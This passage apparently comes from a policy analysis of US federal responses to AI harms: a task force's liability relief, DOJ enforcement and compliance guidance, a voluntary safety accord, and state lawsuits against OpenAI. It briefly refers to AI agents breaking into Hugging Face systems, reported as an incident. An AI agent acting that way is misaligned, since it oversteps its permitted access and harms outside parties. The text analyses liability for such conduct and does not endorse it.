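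A month later the same task force seems to have changed direction. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the task force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months so that companies would report more incidents. The account may be unreliable, because Emergent is a software vendor and its article places the meeting both on a Thursday and on November 14, which was a Saturday. If the account is right, the policy is a reasonable way to learn about incidents, but it is hard to combine with a promise that liability will keep companies careful. How much it weakens that promise depends largely on whether victims could still sue.

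*Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the task force will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement. Its stated targets are foreign states, criminal gangs, and people or firms that use AI for fraud. Pursuing them is a good use of existing law, but it doesn't test whether a developer is liable when nobody intended the harm. The task force also absorbed the unit that challenges state AI laws in court.

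The December guidance may be more useful. The Department of Justice (2026) says prosecutors will use it to assess compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Stephen Weiss, one of the task force's leaders, said companies should limit what their agents may do, monitor them in real time and welcome independent testing. A plaintiff in a negligence case could cite the guidance as evidence of what a careful company does, which would help with the shortage of settled norms, though guidance can't satisfy the CFAA's intent requirement.

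The voluntary accord might also reduce harm. Its first deadlines include hiring outside safety auditors by the end of December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). But the accord is separate from both existing law and new legislation, so we could learn little from its success about how well either works.

As of early December, no federal agency appears to have sued or charged an AI developer over a break-in by its agents. Federal prosecutors brought an AI-related case in March against three people accused of conspiring to divert servers to China, but it concerned export controls (Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The same month, the Defense Department used a 2018 law on supply-chain security to exclude Anthropic from some of its work, after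 a contract dispute in which the company refused to let the department use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A divided appeals court upheld the exclusion, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to LawAI. So federal officials can use an existing statute forcefully against an AI company, but they haven't yet done so over harm to an outsider.

The government has fair excuses. The public learned of the Hugging Face break-in less than five months ago, complicated investigations often take longer, and prosecutors may be working on one in secret. Bessent could also say that liability depends mainly on private suits, which don't require federal action. But the most obvious private plaintiff doesn't want to sue, and existing criminal law may not apply. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who proposed damages for near misses, has warned that current law might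 hold nobody liable when an AI agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it.

So far, a state and a nonprofit are doing most of the testing of existing law. California's suit against OpenAI relies on general laws about unfair competition and public nuisance, as people who favor existing law recommend. Florida's attorney general, who accuses OpenAI of facilitating the shooting at Florida State University, has gone further and asked for a new law with heavy fines and payments to victims, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.
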